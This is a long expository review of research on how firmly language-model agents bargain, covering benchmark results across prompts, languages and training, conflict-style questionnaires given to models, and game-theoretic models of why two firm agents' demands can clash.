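TERMS-Bench doesn't test other parts of the definition. All the models had the same instructions and haggled only over price, and the six partners are one program with different settings, so they differ less than six people would. Each model also played each negotiation only once. The scores therefore don't show whether the models would rank in the same order in another language, with another prompt or in a second run at ordinary settings.

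### Bargaining power and a description of the house

A model that bargains firmly but sensibly should still ask for more when it is in a strong position. The small OpenAI models that Shah and colleagues tested often didn't respond to bargaining power, and sometimes they responded in the wrong direction. The clearest case is o4-mini, which was given details of the house and of recent sales nearby. The median sale price was $235,000, the most the buyer could pay, when the buyer was in the stronger position, but only $226,300 when the seller was. As a buyer, o4-mini also conceded in its sharpest bursts when it had the advantage.

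A model that ignores bargaining power may still have a stable trait, since settling at the same price whatever its position is both consistent and rigid. Stronger evidence against a trait is that GPT-4.1-mini's price depended on a description of the house that had no bearing on either side's limit or position. With the description in the prompt, its median price was between $230,000 and $233,800 in all six scenarios. Without it, the median was $225,000, the seller's limit, in all six. Removing the description lowered the price by 50 to 88 per cent of the zone of possible agreement, more than any change in the parties' power did.

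One test would show GPT-4.1-mini to be a generous buyer, while the other would show either a ruthless buyer or a seller with no resistance, which self-play can't tell apart. The description included the prices of comparable houses, and both copies may have moved toward those prices. That would be a reasonable use of market information when a buyer doesn't know the other side's limit, but it would mean that the model's apparent toughness came from what was in the prompt.

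### The same bargaining in another language

In *The Language of Bargaining*, Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran 4,320 games, each between two different models from a set of four: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models played three types of bargaining game in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. The rules stayed in English, and one added sentence told the models to speak and bargain only in the chosen language.

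In the ultimatum game, responders accepted 93.1 per cent of proposals in English, 86.7 per cent in Punjabi and 84.4 per cent in Gujarati. They accepted 88.3 per cent in Hindi, but that drop from English could be due to chance. Proposers offered an average of 43 out of 100 in English and 38 in Punjabi. Rewording the added sentence, or writing it in the target language, left the pattern much the same.

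Haggling over a price was less sensitive to language. A buyer and a seller divided a surplus of 20, and the seller got 7.1 in English and between 7.9 and 8.2 in the other languages. None of these differences was statistically significant. The main change was that negotiations in Punjabi lasted slightly longer, at 3.4 rounds compared with 3.1. However, some of these older models must have agreed to prices beyond one side's limit, because the seller's gains in English had a standard deviation of 12.4, and gains between 0 and 20 with an average of 7.1 can't have one above 9.6. Such deals add noise that could hide a real difference between languages.

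Sinha and colleagues averaged over all the pairings of models, so their results show that language shifts behaviour but not whether it changes which model is toughest. If every model bargained a little harder in Punjabi, that would be an effect of the situation, and toughness could still be a trait.

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, found a much larger effect, and it depended on the instructions. Two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargained over 12 items from Craigslist, in English or in Korean. The seller was sometimes in urgent need of cash. The buyer's prompt told it to be cooperative and concede readily, told it to be headstrong and concede slowly, or added nothing. Each combination ran three times per item. These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal:

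| Buyer's instruction | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| None | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |
| All | 52.5% | 77.3% |

The buyers' opening offers were almost identical in the two languages. The difference came later, mostly from the sellers. Eom and Khandwekar measured concessions as a fraction of the gap between the two sides' private targets. Sellers conceded 0.35 more of that gap in Korean, while buyers conceded slightly less. Prices in completed deals were also lower in Korean, but they are hard to compare because the deals in the two languages covered different items.

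The instruction to be headstrong made deals rarer in Korean and slightly more common in English. With about 70 negotiations behind each figure, the English increase could be chance, but the instruction clearly didn't make the English buyer any harder to deal with. Much of this comes from how English buyers behaved by default. With no instruction and a seller in no hurry, they reached a deal in only 11 per cent of negotiations. They usually walked away within eight turns because they treated their target price as a hard limit. This looks more like a misreading of the word "target" than toughness, and it makes the headline gap specific to this model and this prompt.

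When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, Korean again produced more deals, by 13.9 percentage points, but the uncertainty range extended down to zero. They also translated the instructions along with the conversation, so the Korean word for "headstrong" may be weaker or stronger than the English one. Because both sides always spoke the same language, the experiment can't show whether the Korean buyer or the Korean seller caused the change. Even so, testing this agent in English would have given a poor estimate of how often it would close a deal in Korean.

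### Telling a model to be a hardliner

If toughness were a fixed trait, instructions would hardly change it, and if it were only a matter of instructions, a model told to be tough would bargain as toughly as a program written to be. Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this in their freight study. A broker that set its prices by formula bargained with five kinds of trucker. Each kind existed as a scripted program and as a prompt for GPT-OSS 20B:

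| Trucker's style | Deals, scripted | Deals, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Matches the broker's concessions | 93.3% | 91.7% |
| Waits for the deadline | 100.0% | 71.6% |
| Opens very high, then barely moves | 24.4% | 63.0% |
| Hardliner | 4.4% | 52.9% |

The scripted hardliner made only 2 deals in 45, but a much larger run with the same broker and script gave a similar rate of 4.6 per cent. The language model in the same role made a deal more than half the time. It opened by asking for 90 per cent of the price range above the minimum, as its prompt specified, but its deals closed at 34 per cent of the range on average. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes ignored the instruction to walk away.

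The prompt capped each concession and allowed larger ones in later rounds, while the script followed a fixed curve, so some of the gap may come from the prompt's wording. The model also wasn't softer in every role, since it closed fewer deals than the script when told to wait for the deadline. The comparison does show that an opening demand is easier to instruct than a refusal. The model states its opening demand once, but it has to refuse again in every round as the other side improves its offer. This is one 20-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might follow its instructions better.

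### Training a personality

Training changes the model itself, so a trained habit might persist in situations where an instructed one would not. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models toward either the "Thinking" (logic and consistency) or the "Feeling" (empathy and personal values) side of the Myers–Briggs personality scheme. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. None of the 12,159 pairs was chosen to teach negotiation. The models' scores on general ability tests mostly moved by about a percentage point or less, so the training didn't simply make them better or worse at everything.

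They then gave the models bargaining tasks in which a model could accept an offer, make a counteroffer or leave. In one task, a program answered the model's counteroffers, and the model had up to three choices. Training barely affected three of the models, which left in at most 1.2 per cent of these negotiations whatever their training. The fourth, Qwen2.5 3B, changed dramatically, as its rates of leaving show:

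| Task for Qwen2.5 3B | Before training | "Thinking" | "Feeling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opening offer | 2.0% | 0.5% | 15.7% |
| Invented offers at 40–90% of the asking price | 8.9% | 0.9% | 28.0% |
| A program that answers back | 7.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| A history of offers from human bargaining | 85.2% | 27.4% | 99.7% |

In every row, the "Thinking" version walked away least often and the "Feeling" version most often, which is the kind of stable order a trait requires. But the walk-away rates depend so heavily on the task that no single rate describes the model. Before any training, Qwen2.5 3B walked away from 2 per cent of negotiations in one task and 85 per cent in another.

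The direction of the effect is also hard to guess from the labels, since few people would expect training in empathy to make a negotiator walk out. Walking out is also different from bargaining hard, because a seller who leaves after a low offer gives up the chance to counter, and a firm seller would usually stay and ask for more. Principals who want a tough agent can't assume that a tough-sounding personality will produce one.

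Liu and colleagues also tested whether instructions could undo the training by telling the "Feeling" version to make decisions by logic, and giving the other version the opposite instruction. Across all their tasks, 73.9 per cent of 138 comparisons kept the direction of the trained change. That figure slightly overstates how well the training held up, because comparisons in which training had changed nothing also count as kept. In the four bargaining tasks, training had changed nothing in 14 of the 32 comparisons, and 13 of the other 18 kept their direction. The opposing instruction cut the "Feeling" version's rate of leaving in the second task from 28.0 to 2.3 per cent, below the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. On single opening offers, it reduced the rate only from 15.7 to 11.3 per cent, still far above the untrained model's 2 per cent.

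The same training therefore had a large effect on one model and almost none on three others, and the same instruction removed that effect in one task but not in another. Interactions like these account for most of the variance. All four models date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. The researchers ran the training only once per version, so a repeat might affect a different model.

### Predicting a model from a few test cases

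For a buyer of AI agents, whether a short test predicts what an agent will do might matter more than whether toughness is a trait. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (presented at ICML 2026), using more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models played game-theoretic scenarios that involved cooperation, competition and coordination rather than haggling over a price. The method used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in unseen ones, with an average R² of 0.51 and a best of 0.70.

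R² is the share of the variation in behaviour that a forecast accounts for, so a perfect forecast scores 1. If a model's behaviour varied across new scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a forecast with an R² of 0.51 would typically miss by about 14 points, and one with an R² of 0.70 by about 11. Forecasts this accurate are useful for warning that an agent tends to exploit or forgive its partners, but they are too coarse to predict a price. For the camera, a 14-point error in the seller's share means an error of almost 6 in the price.

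Part of that success may come from patterns that all the models share, such as cooperating more in some games than in others, and those patterns are not evidence of a trait. Za and colleagues also found large differences between model families. Some models responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". An instruction that makes one vendor's agent bargain harder could make another's compromise more, so a prompt tuned on one model needs to be tested again on the next.

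### At which level is toughness stable?

When the prompt, language and rules are held fixed, models differ in how much of the surplus they get, and their ranking is fairly steady across opponents and goods. The ranking is somewhat less steady across roles and partly breaks down in the hardest negotiations. These results describe a model together with its prompt, but the model itself also has some bargaining tendency, since models with identical prompts ended up far apart in TERMS-Bench. In one of Anthropic's agent markets, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. But Liang and Xu found that an instruction about patience changed the division of the surplus more than any other factor they varied. These findings are compatible because how much each factor matters depends on how widely the researchers vary it. A strong instruction given to similar models will seem to matter more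 than a mild one given to very different models.

The label "hard" or "soft" should therefore apply to the deployed agent that matters to a principal, which includes the model, the prompt, the language, the information in the context and the rules of the market. Nobody has yet shown that a ranking from one such combination holds for another that differs in several of these components at once. To learn how an agent will bargain, its owner should test it as deployed, in both roles if it will have both, and include some negotiations where the zone of possible agreement is narrow. The owner should retest it after any change to the prompt or the model, including an update the developer releases under the same name.

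## Do conflict-style questionnaires show how an agent will bargain?

Testing an agent as deployed can take hundreds of negotiations, while a questionnaire takes a few minutes. Psychologists have used short questionnaires since the 1970s to sort people into styles of handling conflict, and researchers now sort language models into the same styles. If an agent's style predicted its offers, its owner could skip much of the testing.

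### Two concerns and five styles

The questionnaires share the idea behind the dual-concern model, which Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin set out in 1986. The model describes a person in a conflict on two separate scales, concern for their own outcome and concern for the other side's, so a person can care a lot about both or about neither.

The camera sale needs a second issue to show all five styles. Suppose the seller also has a lens worth 5 to the seller and 35 to the buyer.

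| Style | Concern for own outcome | Concern for the other's | What the camera's seller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | High | Low | Holds out for 135 |
| Accommodating | Low | High | Lets the buyer have the camera for 105 |
| Avoiding | Low | Low | Stops answering messages |
| Compromising | Middle | Middle | Splits the difference at 120 |
| Collaborating | High | High | Learns that the buyer wants the lens, and sells both for 140 |

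If the seller sells only the camera, for 120, each side gains 20. If the seller sells both items for 140, each side gains 35, because the lens is worth more to the buyer than to the seller. Collaborating can therefore leave both sides better off than splitting the difference. Compromising is a middle position in this model, since accommodating and collaborating both show more concern for the other side. An agent with a low score for compromising may still be very willing to make a deal if it scores high for collaborating.

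If price is the only issue, the agents have nothing to collaborate on, because any gain for the seller is an equal loss for the buyer. Price haggling like that in TERMS-Bench can therefore distinguish competing agents from accommodating ones, but not collaborating agents from compromising ones.

### Choosing between statements or rating them

The best-known questionnaire is the Thomas-Kilmann instrument, by the management researchers Kenneth Thomas and Ralph Kilmann. According to *Thomas Kilmann Four Instruments* (2018), people read 30 pairs of statements and choose the one in each pair that better describes their behaviour in a conflict. Each of the five styles is paired three times with each of the other four, so it appears in 12 pairs. A style's score is the number of times the person chose it. In one pair from *Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument (Variant)*, an online version at the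 University of Nevada, Las Vegas, people choose between trying to find a compromise and trying to deal with everyone's concerns.

Afzalur Rahim's 1983 inventory measures similar styles, named dominating, obliging, avoiding, compromising and integrating. People rate each statement on a five-point scale instead of choosing between two statements, so the same person can score high on all five styles.

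Thomas and Kilmann made people choose between two statements because people like to appear cooperative. They tested how desirable each statement sounded and paired those that sounded equally good, according to Kilmann Diagnostics' *Does a Conflict Instrument Assess “Looking Good” or Actual Behavior?* Kilmann, whose company sells training based on the instrument, writes in *A Brief History of the Thomas-Kilmann Conflict Mode Instrument* that this cut social desirability bias to 17 per cent, from an average of over 90 per cent on three earlier questionnaires.

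Because the questionnaire forces a choice between statements, the five scores always add up to 30. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) explains that simple scores of this kind do not allow valid comparisons between respondents. If a model chooses the collaborating statement all 12 times, the other four styles share the remaining 18 points, an average of 4.5 each, so its competing score will usually be low even if it bargains hard. The fixed total also makes the styles look opposed, because if all five scores vary equally across respondents, the average correlation between two of them has to be −0.25. If one model scores 8 on competing and another scores 4, the first prefers competing to its other styles more than the second does, but the scores don't show that it would demand more for a camera.

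A person's measured style also depends partly on which of the two questionnaires they answer. In *Measuring Conflict Management Styles*, Ben‐Yoav and Banai had 133 business students rate themselves and their teammates on both questionnaires during a simulation game, and agreement between the questionnaires was moderately low.

### What the styles predict in people

People's answers predict only some of their behaviour in a conflict. *Validity of self-reported conflict handling preferences and the role of self-enhancement* (Johnson and Hall, 2018) compared people's answers to a similar questionnaire with their behaviour in a role-played conflict. Only the forcing style, which corresponds to competing, predicted what they did. *Predicting conflict acts using behavior and style measures* (Davis, Schoenfeld and Flores, 2018) found that questions about specific behaviour predicted how students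 acted in everyday conflicts better than questions about style did. The students reported those conflicts from memory, so part of the match could reflect how they remember themselves.

The most useful evidence about bargaining is *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 28 studies comparing negotiators who cared about the other side's outcome with negotiators who cared only about their own. The first group argued less, did more joint problem-solving and reached deals with a higher total value, but only when their resistance to yielding was high or unknown. Resistance to yielding means an unwillingness to drop below a certain gain, so it is close to firmness.

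The camera and lens show how this could happen. Suppose the parties like each other and yield easily. They settle on 120 in the first exchange without mentioning the lens. Now suppose they like each other just as much, but each insists on a gain of at least 30. No price for the camera alone can satisfy both, since the surplus is only 40. They have to look for something else to trade, and selling the lens as well for 140 gives each 35.

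Summaries of this finding often omit "or unknown", which matters for AI agents. Studies that did not establish how firmly people held out gave the same result as studies of people who held out firmly, perhaps because people usually resist conceding without being told to. A language model may not resist in this way. For example, GPT-4o agents offered five chips for one. A questionnaire that shows only that an agent is cooperative could therefore be as likely to predict worse joint deals as better ones.

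De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon also found that the results depended on how researchers treated pairs who reached no agreement. The same choice changes the concession rates and savings measured in experiments with AI agents.

### Sorting language models into the five styles

Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) applied the five styles to language models in *Pancasila-Dilemmas*. Pancasila is the set of five principles on which the Indonesian state is founded. GPT-4o turned Indonesian news stories into 1,834 dilemmas with four possible actions each, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each action with one of the styles. Five people from a group of 185 Indonesians answered each question, and 50 language models took the same multiple-choice test.

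In a second test, the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing from options, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into styles. For most models, the large majority of answers were collaborating, often more than 75 per cent, while the human answers were spread more evenly across the styles. GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-Max leaned furthest towards collaborating. SeaLLMs-v3-7B and Sahabatai, which had extra training on Southeast Asian or Indonesian text, were closer to the human pattern because they gave more avoiding and competing answers.

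Part of this gap may come from the design. The only human answers that Supryadi and colleagues describe are choices among four actions, while the models wrote freely. In 92.3 per cent of the questions, the four actions had four different styles, so one of the five styles was missing. If collaborating was missing as often as any other style, someone who always wanted to collaborate could have done so in only about 80 per cent of the questions. Free text has no such limit, because a writer can always promise to consult and satisfy everyone. A fairer comparison would use the styles of the actions that people and models chose in the multiple-choice test.

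The human spread also combines 185 people, each of whom might have a consistent style, while each model is a single respondent. The models were prompted to answer as a citizen who practises values such as unity and democracy, which probably encouraged answers about consensus.

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* assigned the five styles to the parties by prompt instead of measuring them. Mediation succeeded in 95 per cent of cases when the parties compromised and 29 per cent when they competed. In a second set of results, the figures were 99 and 11 per cent. Collaborating parties succeeded about as often as compromising ones, and accommodating parties slightly less often. The main difference was therefore whether the parties competed, which matches the finding that only the forcing style predicted people's behaviour. Because the styles were assigned, the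 results show that models can follow them, but not that a model has a style of its own.

### Disputes between people and between models

Two studies by Deuksin Kwon, Kaleen Shrestha and colleagues come closer to real conflict, because the disputants had to reach a settlement and scored points for it. A buyer thought the basketball jersey ordered for a sick nephew was the wrong one, and the buyer and seller had posted angry reviews of each other. The settlement had to cover a refund, the removal of the reviews and apologies. The human data were 248 conversations between people playing these roles.

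Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, had four models each play out the dispute 250 times against copies of themselves. Each agent's prompt gave it a personality profile, using adjectives for the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality psychologists use most. The researchers drew the profiles to match the mix of personalities among the human participants.

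| Disputants | Average rounds | Conversations ending in a walk-away | Average gap between the two sides' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

The models all had a similar mix of personalities, so their profiles can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet never walked away while another model did so in more than half of its disputes. Angry language didn't predict walking away either. A program that rates anger in text scored the models' messages as angrier than people's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's as the angriest.

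The second study, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), examined whether personality traits affect dispute outcomes in the same way for people and models. GPT-4o mini played 500 disputes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash played 250 each. The researchers estimated how each disputant's score, out of 100, depended on its own traits, its partner's traits and its role. Each unit of agreeableness lowered a disputant's own score by 4.4 points for GPT-4o mini, 2.5 for Claude and 4.5 for Gemini. No trait predicted the human scores.

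The human estimate for agreeableness was +0.7 points, with a margin of error from about −2.6 to +4.0. If the trait scales are comparable, an effect as large as Claude's is barely consistent with the human data, and effects as large as the other two models' are unlikely. But more neurotic human disputants were less likely to accept an offer.

Two features of the prompts make the models' results harder to interpret. First, the researchers tied the importance of the apology to the agent's agreeableness, so agreeable agents differed in their goals as well as their manner. Second, the prompt told agents to offer at least one compromise or concession whenever they rejected an offer. The models conceded sooner and more persistently than people, which Kwon and colleagues suggest is a sign that they accommodated too early, but the models may have been following this instruction.

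Neither study included a conflict-style questionnaire. The Big Five profile was part of the agent's instructions, so the results show that describing an agent as agreeable can lower its score. They don't show whether an agent that describes itself as agreeable will score lower.

### From an answer to a bargain

The strongest reason to doubt a model's questionnaire answers is that they often fail to match its behaviour in other tasks. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict what they did. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined whether better questions would help, testing 11 models on four tasks: a risky card game, resisting social pressure, reporting confidence honestly and avoiding stereotypes. Big Five answers predicted almost nothing, but answers to questions about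 the specific task did better. On the first three tasks, these answers had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour when the questions and the task were in the same conversation, similar to the human figure.

When the questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations, as they would if someone tested an agent and deployed it later, only two of the 11 models still showed a clear positive correlation between their answers and their behaviour. The drop was largest for social pressure, the closest of the four tasks to facing a demanding opponent, where the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. The models' answers stayed fairly similar between the two set-ups but their behaviour changed, so answering the questions first had apparently influenced what they did next. A bargaining agent that has just endorsed "I am usually firm" might hold out longer than it otherwise would.

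Social desirability is another problem for conflict-style questionnaires. Okada and colleagues had nine models answer a Big Five questionnaire as 50 invented people, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression. With ratings, all 45 scores (five traits for nine models) shifted significantly in the flattering direction. With forced choices between equally desirable statements, only four did. This supports using the Thomas-Kilmann forced-choice format for models rather than Rahim's ratings. But Thomas and Kilmann matched their statements by how desirable people found them half a century ago, and a model trained to be a helpful assistant may rate the collaborating statement as more desirable than the one paired with it. A conflict questionnaire for models would need new desirability ratings, like those Okada and colleagues made for their statements.

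The wording of the Thomas-Kilmann statements is also public, so a model may have read them, along with the scoring key and articles that recommend collaborating. It could then recognise which style each statement stands for and answer from what it has read about the test. None of these studies measured how much this happens. A simple check would be to reword the statements while keeping their meaning. A large change in scores would show that the model was responding to the wording.

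Value dilemmas also differ from bargaining because a model can be generous in them without giving anything up. A camera seller's agent that concedes 10 to preserve goodwill leaves its principal with 10 less, whereas a model that advises a village to hold a dialogue loses nothing if the dialogue fails.

Researchers often use one model to classify the answers of others. Supryadi and colleagues report no check of GPT-4o-mini's style labels. Kwon and colleagues had human annotators check a model's labels for the types of argument in the disputes, and the annotators judged 81 per cent of them correct. However, the annotators had agreed poorly when they labelled the conversations themselves, so they marked the model's labels as right or wrong instead. This may have made them more likely to accept the model's labels.

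A model's questionnaire answers may be a poor guide to its behaviour. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a questionnaire about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too often, and compared the answers of 25 models with ratings of 2,500 samples of their behaviour. The average correlation between the models' answers and people's ratings was only 0.09. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' answers correlated at 0.53 with other language models' ratings but at 0.18 with people's. A model's description of itself can therefore agree with another model's judgement of it without either matching what people see.

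### Giving the same agents both tests

None of these studies had the same agents answer a conflict-style questionnaire and then bargain. A direct test would do this with several agents, each a model paired with a prompt. The agents would answer reworded statements several times, both as ratings and as forced choices. In new conversations, they would buy and sell against the same scripted partners, with known limits and a payoff that counts for their principals. Some negotiations would need a second issue like the lens, so that collaborating could produce a better deal than compromising.

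The researchers should write down what each style predicts before they see the results:

| Style with the highest score | Prediction for the agent's bargaining |
|---|---|
| Competing | High opening demands, a large surplus share and more feasible impasses |
| Accommodating | Low acceptance thresholds for a seller and a small surplus share |
| Avoiding | Early exits, even when a worthwhile deal exists |
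| Compromising | Prices near the middle and few trades across issues |
| Collaborating | More trades across issues and a larger total gain for both sides |

Such a study would need many agents. Kocielnik and colleagues note that broad traits in people rarely correlate with specific behaviour at more than 0.20. Researchers would need about 194 agents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.20, and about 33 for 0.47, the typical human correlation between a specific intention and behaviour. With only 13 models, as in TERMS-Bench, a correlation would have to reach 0.55 to be statistically significant. Agents built on the same model would also tend to bargain alike, so 40 prompts for one model would provide much less evidence than 40 models.

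The questionnaire would also have to be worth using instead of a short bargaining test. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in behaviour, while Za and colleagues accounted for 51 per cent on average after observing models in 5 to 10 scenarios. Their games were not price negotiations, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a few trial negotiations are easy to run with an AI agent.

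Half of the agents should bargain before they answer the questionnaire. If the agents that answered it first bargain differently from the others, the questionnaire is changing the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

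## When do two firm agents make demands that cannot both be met?

Two agents' demands are incompatible when they add up to more than there is to divide. The camera seller that held out for 124 reached no deal with its own copy, which stopped at 116 as the buyer, because each claimed 24 of a surplus of 40. The same seller could have sold to a buyer who would pay 130. Even a perfect measure of one agent's firmness would therefore not show whether it will reach a deal, because that also depends on how much the other side holds out for.

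### The demand game

John Nash described the simplest version of this problem in 1953. In the Nash demand game, two players each name a share of 100 at the same time, without talking. Each player gets what it asked for if the two demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise both get nothing.

A player who can foresee the other's demand should claim exactly the rest. Against someone who will ask for 70, the best demand is 30, since 31 would leave both with nothing and 29 would leave 1 unclaimed. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. There are 101 such pairs in whole numbers. There is one more equilibrium, in which both demand 100 and get nothing, because a player can't gain by asking for less when the other claims everything.

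Game theory alone therefore gives a player little guidance. A split of 70 to 30 is as stable as an even one, and a player who expects to get 70 will clash with one who expects to get 50. A player's best demand depends on what it believes others will ask for, and a high demand does best when most others make low ones. Suppose the other side is equally likely to ask for 40, 50 or 60. A demand of 40 always succeeds, while a demand of 60 succeeds a third of the time and earns 20 on average. But if 80 per cent of the others ask for 40, a demand of 60 earns 48 on average.

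### A population of soft and firm agents

Suppose there are only two kinds of agent. Soft agents demand 40 of the 100 and firm ones demand 60:

| Agent's earnings | Against a soft agent | Against a firm agent |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 40 | 40 |
| Firm | 60 | 0 |

Suppose a firm agent earns 60 against a soft agent and nothing against another firm agent, while a soft agent always earns 40. If a share *q* of the agents is firm and pairs form at random, a firm agent earns 60(1 − *q*) on average. When one agent in ten is firm, a firm agent averages 54, so principals have a reason to switch to firm agents. When half are firm, it averages 30, and they have a reason to switch back. The mix settles where 60(1 − *q*) = 40, so *q* = 1/3 and two firm agents meet in (1/3)² = 1/9 of negotiations.

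These clashes destroy 11 of every 100 on average. Another 9 is lost because two soft agents meet in 4 of 9 negotiations and leave 20 unclaimed each time. The average pair earns 80, the same as two soft agents would, so the principals as a group gain nothing from firmness, even though each has reason to use it a third of the time.

Clashes become much more common as the two demands move apart. With a soft demand of *s* and a firm demand of *h*, the share of firm agents settles at 1 − *s*/*h*:

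| Soft demand | Firm demand | Firm agents | Pairs that clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 55 | 18% | 3% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% | 11% |
| 30 | 70 | 57% | 33% |
| 20 | 80 | 75% | 56% |

How often firm agents clash also depends on the rules. If two soft agents could share the 20 they left unclaimed, each would earn 50, the share of firm agents would settle at a fifth, and 1 pair in 25 would clash. With those payoffs, the game is chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other. Each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but if neither swerves, both get the worst outcome.

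### Why average firmness does not predict conflict

Whether two agents clash depends on what both of them demand, so a population's average demand does not determine how often clashes occur. In the population that is one-third firm, the average demand is 47. If every agent demanded 50, the agents would be firmer on average but would never clash. If half demanded 40 and half demanded 60, the average would also be 50, but a quarter of the pairs would clash because both agents would demand 60.

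Pairs may not form at random either. If both sides use the same language model, a firm agent is more likely than chance to meet another firm one. With ρ as the correlation between the two agents' types, the share of pairs that clash is

*q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*).

With *q* = 1/3, this is 1/9 when ρ is 0, 2/9 when ρ is 0.5, and 1/3 when ρ is 1. In the last case, every agent bargains with another of its own type, so all firm agents fail to reach a deal.

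The figure of 1 in 3 depends on principals keeping their agents after seeing the results. A firm agent earns 60(1 − *q*)(1 − ρ) on average, so once ρ exceeds 1/3, it earns less than 40 however few firm agents there are. Principals who noticed this would abandon firmness, but they may not notice, because they can't tell from a failed negotiation whether the other side was running the same model.

The correlation can also be negative. Suppose every copy of a model demands 65 as a seller and 35 as a buyer. Two copies always reach a deal, although each is firm as a seller. Most models in TERMS-Bench took a larger share as sellers, so real models may have a mild tendency of this kind, which would make their demands more compatible than their average firmness suggests.

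### Commitments made before the other side's is known

Two parties can make firm demands that cannot both be met even when both reason well. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) why a bargainer might want to give up the freedom to concede. In one of his examples, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person and will forfeit $5,000 if the price is higher. Any price above $16,000 would now leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

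A buyer's bet never to pay more than a set price works only if the seller learns of it while still free to give way. If the buyer's limit is below $18,000 and the seller has meanwhile bet never to accept less than that, there will be no sale, although each bet would have been a clever move on its own. Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models two parties who try to commit themselves at the same time, before either knows how much it would lose by backing down. Sometimes both find they would lose too much, and the negotiation ends in an impasse that neither wanted.

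A simplified calculation shows why they would take the risk. Suppose each principal can tell its agent to insist on 60 of the 100, and each agent independently holds to that instruction under pressure 10 per cent of the time. If only one agent holds firm, the other accepts 40. If neither does, they split the money evenly, and if both do, there is no deal. Giving the instruction earns a principal 51 on average instead of 50 if the other principal does not give it, and 49.5 instead of 49 if the other does. Both principals therefore give it, both end up slightly below an even split, and 1 negotiation in 100 fails. If the agents held firm half the time, a principal facing one who gave the instruction would earn 37.5 by giving it too and 45 by not giving it. Each principal would then want to commit only if the other did not, as in the game of chicken.

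A principal can easily commit an AI agent with a line of code that blocks any offer below a set price. Because the other side can't see that code, the commitment does much less than Schelling's bet to make them yield, but it still carries the full risk of a clash. A written instruction is a weaker commitment, since the language model told to act as a hardliner in the freight experiment often gave way.

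### Disagreement about what is fair

Two agents can also clash without either of them being greedy. Suppose two freelancers share a fee of 100 for a job on which one worked 70 hours and the other 30. One fair rule is to split the fee equally, and another is to split it by hours. The total that their agents demand depends on which rule each follows:

| Agent for the 70-hour freelancer | Other agent splits equally | Other agent splits by hours |
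|---|---|---|
| Splits equally | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 30 = 80 |
| Splits by hours | 70 + 50 = 120 | 70 + 30 = 100 |

Two agents that follow the same rule always agree, but two that follow different rules either make demands that cannot both be met or leave money unclaimed, depending on which side each represents. If half of all agents follow each rule, a quarter of the pairs make incompatible demands.

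*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny et al., 2021) argues that research on agents that learn to cooperate has neglected the problem of incompatible demands. Researchers usually test such agents in environments with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept. When there are several, each better for a different party, agents with different norms can fail to cooperate even though each would do well with a partner that shared its norm. In the paper's experiments, agents that could switch between norms cooperated more, but some failures remained because an agent that adapts to any norm its partner proposes is easy to exploit.

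If clashes come from a fixed high demand, copies of one model will therefore clash more than unrelated models do. If the cause is different ideas of fairness, copies never clash, and the risk comes from mixing models from different developers. So a test in which a model bargains only with itself could exaggerate the risk or miss it entirely.

### Measuring the risk pair by pair

Researchers first need the whole distribution of each agent's demands, not just the average. Suppose the lowest price the camera's seller accepts averages 118 over many negotiations, and the highest price the buyer accepts averages 122. These averages are compatible, but the seller's threshold is above the buyer's in 8 per cent of pairs if each threshold varies with a standard deviation of 2, and in 29 per cent if the standard deviation is 5.

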